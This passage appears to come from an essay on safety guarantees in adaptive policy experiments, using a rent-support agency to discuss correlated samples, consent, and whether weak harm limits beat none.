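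The agency could set an absolute limit of 1.5% instead of comparing new policies with the current one. But the current scheme would then violate the limit, so DOPE+ and the algorithms of Zuo and Stradi would have no safe policy to start from. The algorithm of Li, Shu and colleagues could still run, but it would limit only the total violation. An agency whose current scheme is unacceptable would therefore have to give up the strictest guarantees to look for a better one.

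### One judge, one city, one economy

Thousands of people can amount to very few independent trials. If households' welfare scores have a correlation of only 0.01 because they share a rental market, the agency's 10,000 households carry as much information about how a scheme would do in other markets as

10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 99

independent households. Adding more households from the same city can never bring this number above 100.

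The problem is worse for harms that affect a whole city at once, such as landlords leaving the scheme together. If one city tries a scheme and has no such exodus, the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk is still 95%. If ten independent and similar cities try it and none has an exodus, the limit is about 26%, and it takes 59 such cities to bring it down to 5%.

The Wisconsin study had 1,891 cases but only one judge, so the results might differ for a judge who relied more on the flags. In Jordan, the Covid lockdown disrupted the whole labour market and forced the researchers to cancel their six-month survey. A central bank can observe only one economy, so in the calculations by Cogley and colleagues, even a bank that experimented typically needed about ten years or more to identify the right model.

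The usefulness of a 95% guarantee also depends on how many trials there are. A company that runs 1,000 small website experiments can expect at most about 50 of its guarantees to fail, and it can recover from those failures. But a country that reforms its pension system may get only one attempt in a generation, so it also has to ask whether it could recover if the guarantee failed.

### What a limit on harm leaves out about consent

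Suppose two cities run the same trial with tenants and get the same rewards and costs. In one city the tenants volunteered, and in the other the agency enrolled them without telling them. No constraint on outcomes can distinguish the two trials, but the tenants in the second city have a complaint even if nobody lost a home.

A designer could add a record of consent to the state and use a shield to block trials on households that haven't agreed. But the shield couldn't check whether a tenant understood the trial or felt free to refuse an agency that pays the rent. It also couldn't protect people outside the trial, who would pay more too if higher payments pushed up rents across the city.

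Asking for consent also affects what the agency can learn. If the volunteers are mostly up to date with their rent, the agency will learn little about households that already have eviction notices. It might then be tempted to enrol those households without asking, although they have the most to lose.

Caria and colleagues argue that adaptive trials can answer some ethical criticism of experiments, because the algorithm moves participants towards the options that seem to work. They also recommend giving more weight to participants' welfare when they are vulnerable. This responds to the worry that research may not benefit its subjects, but benefiting from a trial doesn't mean that they gave permission for it.

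People may also have a claim to a say in what counts as harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues decline to choose a value for u, the weight on violent crime. They say it depends on society's preferences and that policymakers may need to settle it with the communities affected. The same may be true of the rent agency's limit of 2.5%, which permits 50 more evictions a month than the current scheme causes.

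### Is a weak limit better than none?

Defenders of these methods can reply that governments already experiment on people. A new benefit rule is untested, yet a government may apply it to everyone at once, with no stated limit on harm and no comparison group. An agency that waited for a perfect guarantee would still have to choose a policy, and it might choose a worse one.

The rent example supports this reply. Suppose the true smoothness limit is 0.002 per pound, twice what the agency assumed. A SafeOpt trial that cuts payments by £50 for 1,000 households could lower welfare by 100 points a month and break the agency's threshold. An ordinary reform that cuts payments by £100 for all 10,000 households could lower it by 2,000 points. Even with a false assumption, the trial risks only a twentieth of the harm that the reform does. Auditors and tenants can also hold the agency to a stated limit.

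This is a good argument for limiting the size of a change and the number of people exposed, since those limits work even if the theorem's assumptions fail. It is a weaker argument for advertising a 95% guarantee. With a guarantee, officials might approve trials they would otherwise have refused, and more than 20 such trials could together do more harm than the single reform. A weak bound is better than none if the trials it covers replace a riskier policy, but it can make things worse if it mainly leads to more trials.

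### Where the assumptions come closest

The guarantees are most credible when a programme has many similar units that don't affect one another, outcomes that are quick to measure, and changes that are easy to reverse. Caria and colleagues likewise recommend their method for settings where people arrive over time and their outcomes appear soon. The examples compare roughly as follows:

| Change | Independent units | Wait for the main outcome | Can it be undone? |
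|---|---|---|---|
| Paying rent support two days earlier | Thousands of households | A month or two for arrears | Usually |
| Job-search help in Jordan | Thousands of people, if they don't compete for the same jobs | Two to four months or more | The programme can stop, but a missed job may be gone |
| New threshold for the violence flag | Many cases, but one judge | Until the criminal case ends | The rule can, but not a crime or time in jail |
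| Paying every landlord directly | One rental market | A year or more | Perhaps not |
| Planned inflation | One economy | Often decades to tell which model is right | Only slowly |

The agency could reasonably begin with payment dates. Paying two days earlier would probably not change rents across the city, and caseworkers could exclude households for whom the date matters, such as those already facing eviction. At 1,000 households a month, the agency would have the 2,100 results it needs in a little over two months, plus time for any evictions to appear. No comparable trial could show that paying every landlord directly is safe, because the agency has only one rental market to test it in.
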